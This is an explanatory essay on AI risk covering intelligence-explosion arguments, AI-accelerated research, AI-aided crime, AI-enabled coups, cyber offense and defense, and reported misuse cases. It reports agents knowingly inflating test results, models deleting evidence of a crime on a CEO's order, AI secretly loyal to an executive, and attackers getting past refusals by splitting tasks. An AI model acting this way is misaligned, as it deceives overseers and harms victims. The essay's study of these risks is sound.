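He also expected alignment to be easier. People would have more chance to notice and correct bad behaviour, and a less capable system would be worse at exploiting the difference between the goal its developers gave it and the one they intended. The second benefit lasts only as long as no explosion follows.

A slower rise gives people better chances to prevent a disaster, but they may not use the time and the barriers. Krakovna describes researchers who skip containment because it is a nuisance, and Sotala describes a company that gives its AI broad control of the business because doing so is profitable.

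### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the growth that an explosion would require, which would have to continue until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth is usually too slow for this. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. Intelligence has reached a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and it heads towards infinity as the 18-month mark nears.

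Bostrom gets this result from an equation. The rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power (the skilled effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each further gain requires). If the AI does the work itself, optimization power grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, I.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
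- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the greater effort and the greater difficulty cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

The dispute is largely about whether improving AI gets easier or harder as AI improves. Bostrom pointed to Moore's law, reasoning that computers had kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose greatly, because the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 and the industry had to spend far more on labour and equipment to keep up the pace.

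He thinks most research gets harder over time because people find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would face the same problem, since the difficulty lies in the subject, whoever studies it. Bottlenecks would also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Chip factories and power supplies take time to build, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

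Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to improvements in hardware. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. To warn against extrapolation, he cites a 1960 model in which the world's population, now about eight billion, became infinite by 2026.

Thorstad thinks defenders of an intelligence explosion owe extraordinary evidence because their claim is extraordinary. Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results, comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad considers this a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and therefore little evidence about the hundredth round of improvement.

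Thorstad's argument is strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but weaker against a shorter burst. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a jump from roughly human ability might be enough to be dangerous. Bales and colleagues add that Chalmers's proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough rounds to reach AI far above human level, and each round could take years of trial and error. Their more basic doubt about the thesis is that a "proportionate" increase has no meaning if people can only rank systems by intelligence and can't say that one has twice as much as another. They find neither side fully convincing.

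Thorstad challenged his opponents to produce a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's measure of task length, which has climbed from minutes to hours, now looks like one. But it's far from clear that a task 100 times as long takes 100 times the intelligence, and companies greatly increased their spending on computing while the figure rose.

If Thorstad is right about growth, people who still fear an existential catastrophe have to explain three things. The first is how AI could come to dominate a world that had time to react and produce rivals. The second is how AI could destroy humanity through ordinary means such as hacking, money and influence, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not kill everyone. The third is why, if the danger is far away, anyone should work on it now with methods that may not suit future AI.

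Explaining how humanity could be destroyed is the hardest demand to meet, but it applies only to the worst outcomes. An attack that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe in Sotala's sense, but it would not contradict Thorstad's argument, because he was not writing about misuse or about disasters from which humanity recovers. His point about urgency is much weaker than it was in 2024. Even slow growth would now start from agents that already do a day's skilled work, so the threats need not be distant.

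### Is AI already improving itself?

Two recent tests found that AI could not do AI research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used for AI research.

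OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training. This small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that did not improve performance. Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

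Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky scores, and their working notes show they recognised that this would inflate them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. It is at least a small example of the behaviour Krakovna feared, in which a system understands what people want but does something else.

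The other test, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), was meant to represent research whose results can't be checked automatically. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

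By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

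This estimate warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of real work.

The tests and the assessment are compatible, because an assistant can greatly speed up a laboratory without being able to run it. AISI reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and those jobs may turn out to be the slow tenth in Thorstad's argument. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That counts against the constraints Thorstad describes taking effect immediately, though they could still do so later.

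If the pace of research doubled and stayed there, people would reach each stage in half the time, but that would not be an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says an explosion would also require the acceleration to compound, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think something like this is likely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance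 that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The group's simpler methods extend recent trends and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and one version of its full model gives February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's estimate was the biggest single reason the forecasts changed. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, many of the new forecasts are too early. The group's previous model also gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the world changed quickly or the model was poor, and both explanations leave little reason for confidence in the next date.

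Later reports have not settled whether the gains compound. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Ten days later, AISI wrote that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

AISI is also concerned about a speed-up well short of an explosion. Systems that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons could then arrive before anyone has had time to measure what the systems can do and test safeguards against them.

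## How does capable AI add to the harm people can do on purpose?

AI makes a criminal or terrorist more dangerous by helping him reach a goal he already has. A simple model shows where that help comes in:

expected serious attacks a year = people willing × share who try × chance of success

Multiplying the result by the damage from each success gives the expected harm.

To use invented figures, suppose 10,000 people are willing to carry out some kind of attack, 1% of them try in a given year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. That makes 100 attempts and 0.1 successes a year, or one success every ten years. Now suppose AI triples the number of attempts and makes each one five times as likely to succeed. There would then be 1.5 successes a year, fifteen times as many. If defenders then cut the chance of success tenfold, the figure would fall to 0.15, still 50% higher than at the start.

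If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of successes that year. In this example, the chance rises from about 10% to 78%, and the defence brings it back down to 14%.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated a version of this model for nine kinds of cyberattack, with a separate factor for how many attempts each attacker makes in a year. They estimated that the AI of the time raised the expected harm in seven of the nine. All the factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than skilled ones. However, human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

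*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that, without AI help, there is a 0.15% chance per year that a group of up to five people would start an epidemic that killed over 10,000. The chance would rise to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an average over many years with no attack and a few with very high death tolls. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They had seen the paper's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

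### Novices and experts

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. It could matter most for people who now have no chance of success. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive rarely occur together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will give such a loner the ability of a trained virologist.

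Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against his argument. He replies that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if many unskilled people would like to carry one out.

The number of potential novices is also very large. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He estimates that AI coaching would increase the number of people able to make a dangerous virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. He assumes that a graduate with the necessary skills is only a tenth as likely as a biologist to try, but also that AI would double the share of graduates who would try.

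The share who try is the hardest term to estimate. The United States produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet its deadliest modern bioweapon attack is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This is good evidence that trained biologists almost never want to carry out such an attack, but we can't infer much from it about the loner without that training.

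Amodei concedes that the loner may not want to carry out a biological attack either. It could take months of patient work, might infect the attacker, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years. He also notes that mass murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting in the 1990s and 2000s, with no change in technology to explain the shift. If he is right about this, the low share of people who attempt such attacks today is a poor guide to the share in ten years.

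Experts already have the skill, and AI saves them time. *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the think tank CNAS (2025), finds that human working time often limits what attackers can do in cyberspace, because they have to plan and coordinate operations long in advance. If AI cuts the time an attacker needs for a break-in from a month to a week, he can try about fifty a year instead of twelve. He may instead make fewer attempts and prepare each one better. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for better preparation by making the chance of success depend on how long the attacker works. But it assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so it would miss the extra attempts that AI encourages.

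### Accomplices who refuse or talk

Large crimes usually need helpers, and any of them may give the secret away. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives an equation for this risk. If each of N people has a chance p of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that it comes out within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. One of the paper's cases is the scandal over unsound forensic science at the FBI, which involved up to 500 people and lasted about six years before a whistleblower exposed it. At the leak rate derived from that case, a secret shared by 1,000 people has about a 20% chance of coming out within a year, compared with about 0.25% for a secret shared by ten.

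The rate is very uncertain. The other two cases Grimes used give a rate about sixty times lower, and his data can't include undiscovered conspiracies. But as long as the rate is above zero, someone who replaces 990 accomplices with AI agents is less likely to be betrayed. Some risk remains, because a company that provides the agents may keep records of what they do.

Human helpers may also refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI agents given the same instructions to cheat. In one task, the agent reported the roll of a die, and higher numbers earned more money. Human agents, who could earn a bonus by complying, followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%, according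 to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Those models are old now, and the stakes were small. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 more models with much higher stakes. In his simulation, an employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and later sends a message that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the company's AI agent that the man has been dealt with "permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages. Twelve of the models deleted them at least once in ten runs.

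The other four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence every time, while the company's later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the man every time. The setting was fictional, and some models may have recognised it as a test. Still, the contrast suggests that whether a model obeys a criminal order depends on how its developer builds and trains it, and that developers can change this.

### Seizing power with fewer people

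Rulers need more helpers than any criminal. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and most of the population to keep going to work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might take over a country, argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A plotter today has to win over soldiers, but if machines replace them, he only needs control of the machines. He may not need all of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

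Forethought describes several ways someone might get that control. An army under pressure from a rival might rush to buy combat robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority. The head of an AI company might train systems that appear to serve the army but secretly obey him, then have them build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack the army's machines or design new weapons.

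Amodei likewise worries about having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He writes that autocrats now depend on people who may refuse to be as cruel as ordered. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments, which could use AI to get around legal limits on turning their forces against their own citizens, and AI companies.

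An AI that obeys perfectly makes deliberate harm easier. An army of machines that did exactly what its commander wanted would fire on a crowd if he told it to. This differs from a security firm's agent crashing a hospital's live servers, which the firm never wanted. Forethought therefore expects a risk of coups whether or not developers learn to align AI. If they do, someone can align it to himself and use it to seize power, and if they fail without realising it, he might seize power with systems that later take it from him.

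An AI that sometimes refuses its commander would restore part of the old check, but somebody would have to decide when it should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim the law is on their side. Armies now build their AI systems to follow instructions and leave questions of law to human operators, and they may not trust a machine to judge such a dispute.

A takeover of this kind needs far more than current technology. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, as well as robots that can do a soldier's job. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, makes a smaller claim that could apply sooner. It argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment. But disrupting a government is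 much easier than replacing one, and the post does not show that disruption would lead to a takeover.

### What self-improvement would add

No term in the attack model depends on AI improving itself. An attack's chance of success rises once a system is good enough at the relevant task, whether people or another AI built it.

The system doesn't have to be good at everything either. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if AI abilities remain uneven, the first society-wide harms will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. But even one field may require several skills. Experts whom Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to bioterrorism to layers of Swiss cheese. Help with one layer leaves the others in place, so a system that was excellent at theory but couldn't help with practical work might add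 little.

Self-improvement matters more for seizing power than for causing destruction. A small group can cause destruction with one attack that is hard to stop, but to take power, as Amodei points out, it has to overcome everyone else. It therefore needs a lead over its rivals, which self-improvement could widen. Automated research could also let a chief executive plant secret loyalties in AI systems without any human researcher noticing.

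A lead in AI could have more ordinary causes, such as the cost of training or a government's decision to combine all the leading projects into one. Some abuses of power don't require a lead. Amodei writes that even if several countries had equally good AI, each government could use it to repress its own people, who would have nothing comparable.

### When do defenders gain more?

Defenders have AI too. A hospital can use the same tool as a thief to find a flaw in its software before the thief does. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* considered how AI would affect nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concluded that there was no single answer to which side AI would favor.

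How much AI adds to deliberate harm depends partly on how good both attackers and defenders become. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that when both sides invest more in searching for flaws, further investment favours the defender beyond a certain point. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses. Once the probability passes one half, raising it further leaves him fewer such flaws on average.

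| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As tools improve, they help the attacker at first and hurt him later. But he may need only one flaw, and even in the last row of the table he has a 63% chance of having at least one.

The example also assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. Even the AI system that found 77% of the flaws in a competition patched only 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this gap mathematically. Defenders keep control only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than the rates at which defenders find and patch flaws. The slower rate sets the limit, so an AI that finds flaws ten times as fast may do little for a hospital that takes months to install a fix.

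Delaying defences also leads to more successful attacks in the simple attack model. If the tenfold defence arrived two years after AI had raised the rate to 1.5 successes a year, defenders could expect three successful attacks in those two years, compared with 0.2 at the old rate.

Hospitals have reason to be slow to install updates, because a faulty one could shut down equipment that patients depend on. An attacker whose tool fails can run it again. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality.

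*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents against each other in a hacking contest and found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence when defenders had to keep their systems running. This counts against the idea that attackers must always win, but the contest did not reproduce the long wait for repairs that hospitals face. Defence probably does best where one company can fix its software and send the update to every user within hours. CNAS judges that AI has mostly helped defenders so far and warns that more autonomous systems could change that.

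Many kinds of harm can't be fixed with anything like a software update. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it interferes with social systems, which are complex and slow to change. For example, a bank can't teach all its customers to doubt a familiar voice on the phone as quickly as it can repair its website.

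Biology may be the worst case, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and get it to huge numbers of people. Amodei expects much of the damage to come before defenders can respond, though he thinks better technology might eventually favour defence. Faster vaccines would reduce the damage from an attack even if they didn't prevent it. But Righetti estimates that an epidemic of this kind would kill around 2.5 million people, so a response that saved half of them would still leave more than a million dead.

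## What do attacks and experiments show about misuse so far?

Most public evidence about AI in real attacks comes from the companies whose products the attackers used. These companies can see what a user asked for but often not what happened to the victim, and they know only about the attackers they caught. In biology, the best evidence comes from trials in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without AI.

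### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

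The hackers had written software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. People also chose the targets and decided what data to take.

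Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check all of its output. If no checking were needed, a team that handed over 80% of its work could run five times as many operations, and one that handed over 90% could run ten times as many. The hackers' real gain must have been smaller because checking took time.

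Outside experts were sceptical. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025) that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. The campaign relied mostly on existing open-source tools, which defenders already know how to detect. Anthropic's report also contained no technical traces that other defenders could have checked, such as the addresses or files the hackers used, a criticism covered in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

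Ars Technica also asked whether the hackers might have breached more targets using traditional methods. The report has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they would have. But the share of targets breached is a poor measure if the attackers are short of time. Suppose a team working by hand attacks five targets and breaches two, a success rate of 40%. With AI, the same team attacks 30 in the same time and breaches four. Its success rate drops to 13%, but it has twice as many victims. Attacking on this scale also has a drawback, since the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to the hackers.

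### Cheaper attacks with familiar methods

A year later, Anthropic was finding the same way of working among criminals, activists and spies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The main cyberattacks included:

| Attacker | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, with access to the internal systems of at least 14 |
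| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 targets, including an education company and a retailer that it broke into |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang | Login credentials for more than 40 organisations taken in about 34 hours |

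The activist worked alone and ran the campaign for a month using AI access stolen from other customers. They took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions. They then used Claude to build a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier.

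Once security products can detect a piece of malicious software, attackers have to change it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by forcing them to do this work by hand. The Russian-speaking espionage group automated it with AI agents that watched for detection and rebuilt the software until security products no longer detected it.

Anthropic found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers stole passwords, tricked people with fake messages and exploited outdated systems. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from what was stolen. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so attacks were not necessarily worse when the AI agent acted more independently.

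Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they aren't typical. It has no control group, so its claim about how many people the attacks would once have needed is a judgement. Still, the evidence is better than in 2025, because it covers several unconnected attackers and this time the company published technical traces for some of them. Microsoft had separately described one of the espionage group's methods in July. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no cyberattacks that used its more capable Fable or Mythos models, possibly because those models have stronger safeguards.

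The safeguards on the other models worked unevenly. In a case of surveillance aimed at Iranians, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces across several sessions.

### How many flaws do attackers exploit?

AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws. More than 100,000 were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. But a flaw does damage only if someone exploits it, so the number that attackers use is more important.

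VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws recorded in that period. This low percentage can mislead, because if it stayed constant while the number of recorded flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws would double too. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws would mean about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025.

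The percentage of discovered vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has so far been falling, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Figures from Cisco's security researchers, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), and from Google's, reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026), also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery.

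| Source | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Up 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months | Up 10% |
| Hinton | Up 105% in a year | Up 37% |
| Greig | Monthly total doubled between January and August 2026 | 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's count implies that attackers were exploiting new flaws about two-thirds faster than in 2025, a much larger increase than VulnCheck found. The companies use different lists and periods, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But none of the three counts shows exploitation staying flat or supports the idea that it has kept pace with discovery.

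Flaws found by AI don't seem to be especially dangerous. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. He concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest". It may be too early to tell, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public. Among flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

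Google's researchers think attackers are mainly getting faster at exploiting flaws that already have a fix. Comparing the old and new versions of a program can show where the flaw was, and AI may help attackers do this before everyone has installed the update. If so, AI is helping attackers most between an update's release and its installation, when hospitals and other organisations that update slowly are most vulnerable.

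A scare in October 2026 involved several known bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Researchers had found them in 2024, but the bugs stayed in place because nobody could exploit them. A team at the security company Calif then used AI to help develop working attacks and reported the danger to PHP's maintainers (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*).

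PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that someone had already tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and that mass activity began soon after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update.

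Even so, Whittaker wrote nine days later that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. Defenders had a head start because Calif reported what it found. It isn't clear whether the first attackers used AI, but the case shows that AI can make an old bug dangerous after experts have decided that fixing it can wait.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

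Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Three of the five tasks made up the core of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that these models made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed, but it can't rule out a doubling.

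The partial results favour AI slightly. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

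*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten novices to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Those with AI tended to do better, but ten people are far too few for a firm conclusion.

Tests on a computer had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

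The difference is probably mainly because a correct answer completes a task on a computer but not one in a laboratory. A novice with good written instructions may still contaminate the cells or misuse a machine. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what to do with your hands.

Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. In the DNA assembly part of the trial, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Even in the computer tests, which involved no laboratory work, novices with AI scored lower than the models did alone, so they were not making full use of the models.

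Small numbers are another reason to be careful about the comparison. When about 6% of people finish a task, a study with 153 participants can detect only a very large effect, while a test with many short questions can detect a much smaller one.

These results are also going out of date quickly. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, when leading systems were much weaker than they are in December 2026. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that two 2025 models could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it can no longer say this about its newest models. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences, but it is less certain that they would improve a novice's manual skills in the laboratory. In the trial, people who used AI more heavily or uploaded more photographs of their work were not significantly more likely to succeed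 at growing cells.

### Help for experts

A trained biologist can already do the practical work and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. AI may therefore add more to an expert's abilities than to a novice's, even though the novice has more to learn. If so, experts will reach a dangerous level of ability before trials with novices reveal the risk.

Some tests of written work support this. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a later trial with 33 biologists. Plans by those using the model scored an average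 of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but no plan was fully workable.

Neither test involved laboratory work, so it is unclear whether a better plan would save an expert months or turn out to omit the hardest part.

Anthropic describes five real cases in which working scientists used its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. One scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked the work, so the scientist used weaker models. Anthropic judged that these gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the newer Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

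None of these cases is a known attempt to build a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and the same research could help people prepare for a natural outbreak. When the company checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases count against the idea that only amateurs would turn to a chatbot. They also show that misuse in biology is hard to recognise, because the suspicious requests look much like normal work.

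### Persuasion, propaganda and fraud

AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in direct conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Propagandists often fail to get anyone to listen. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but hardly any real readers responded. Anthropic put the operation at level two on a six-level scale of how far propaganda spreads.

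A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached level four through radio. It used Claude to write material that a local station broadcast every day. Most of the influence campaigns that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine interest, though Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience. The campaigns that did draw interest reached the most people through state media.

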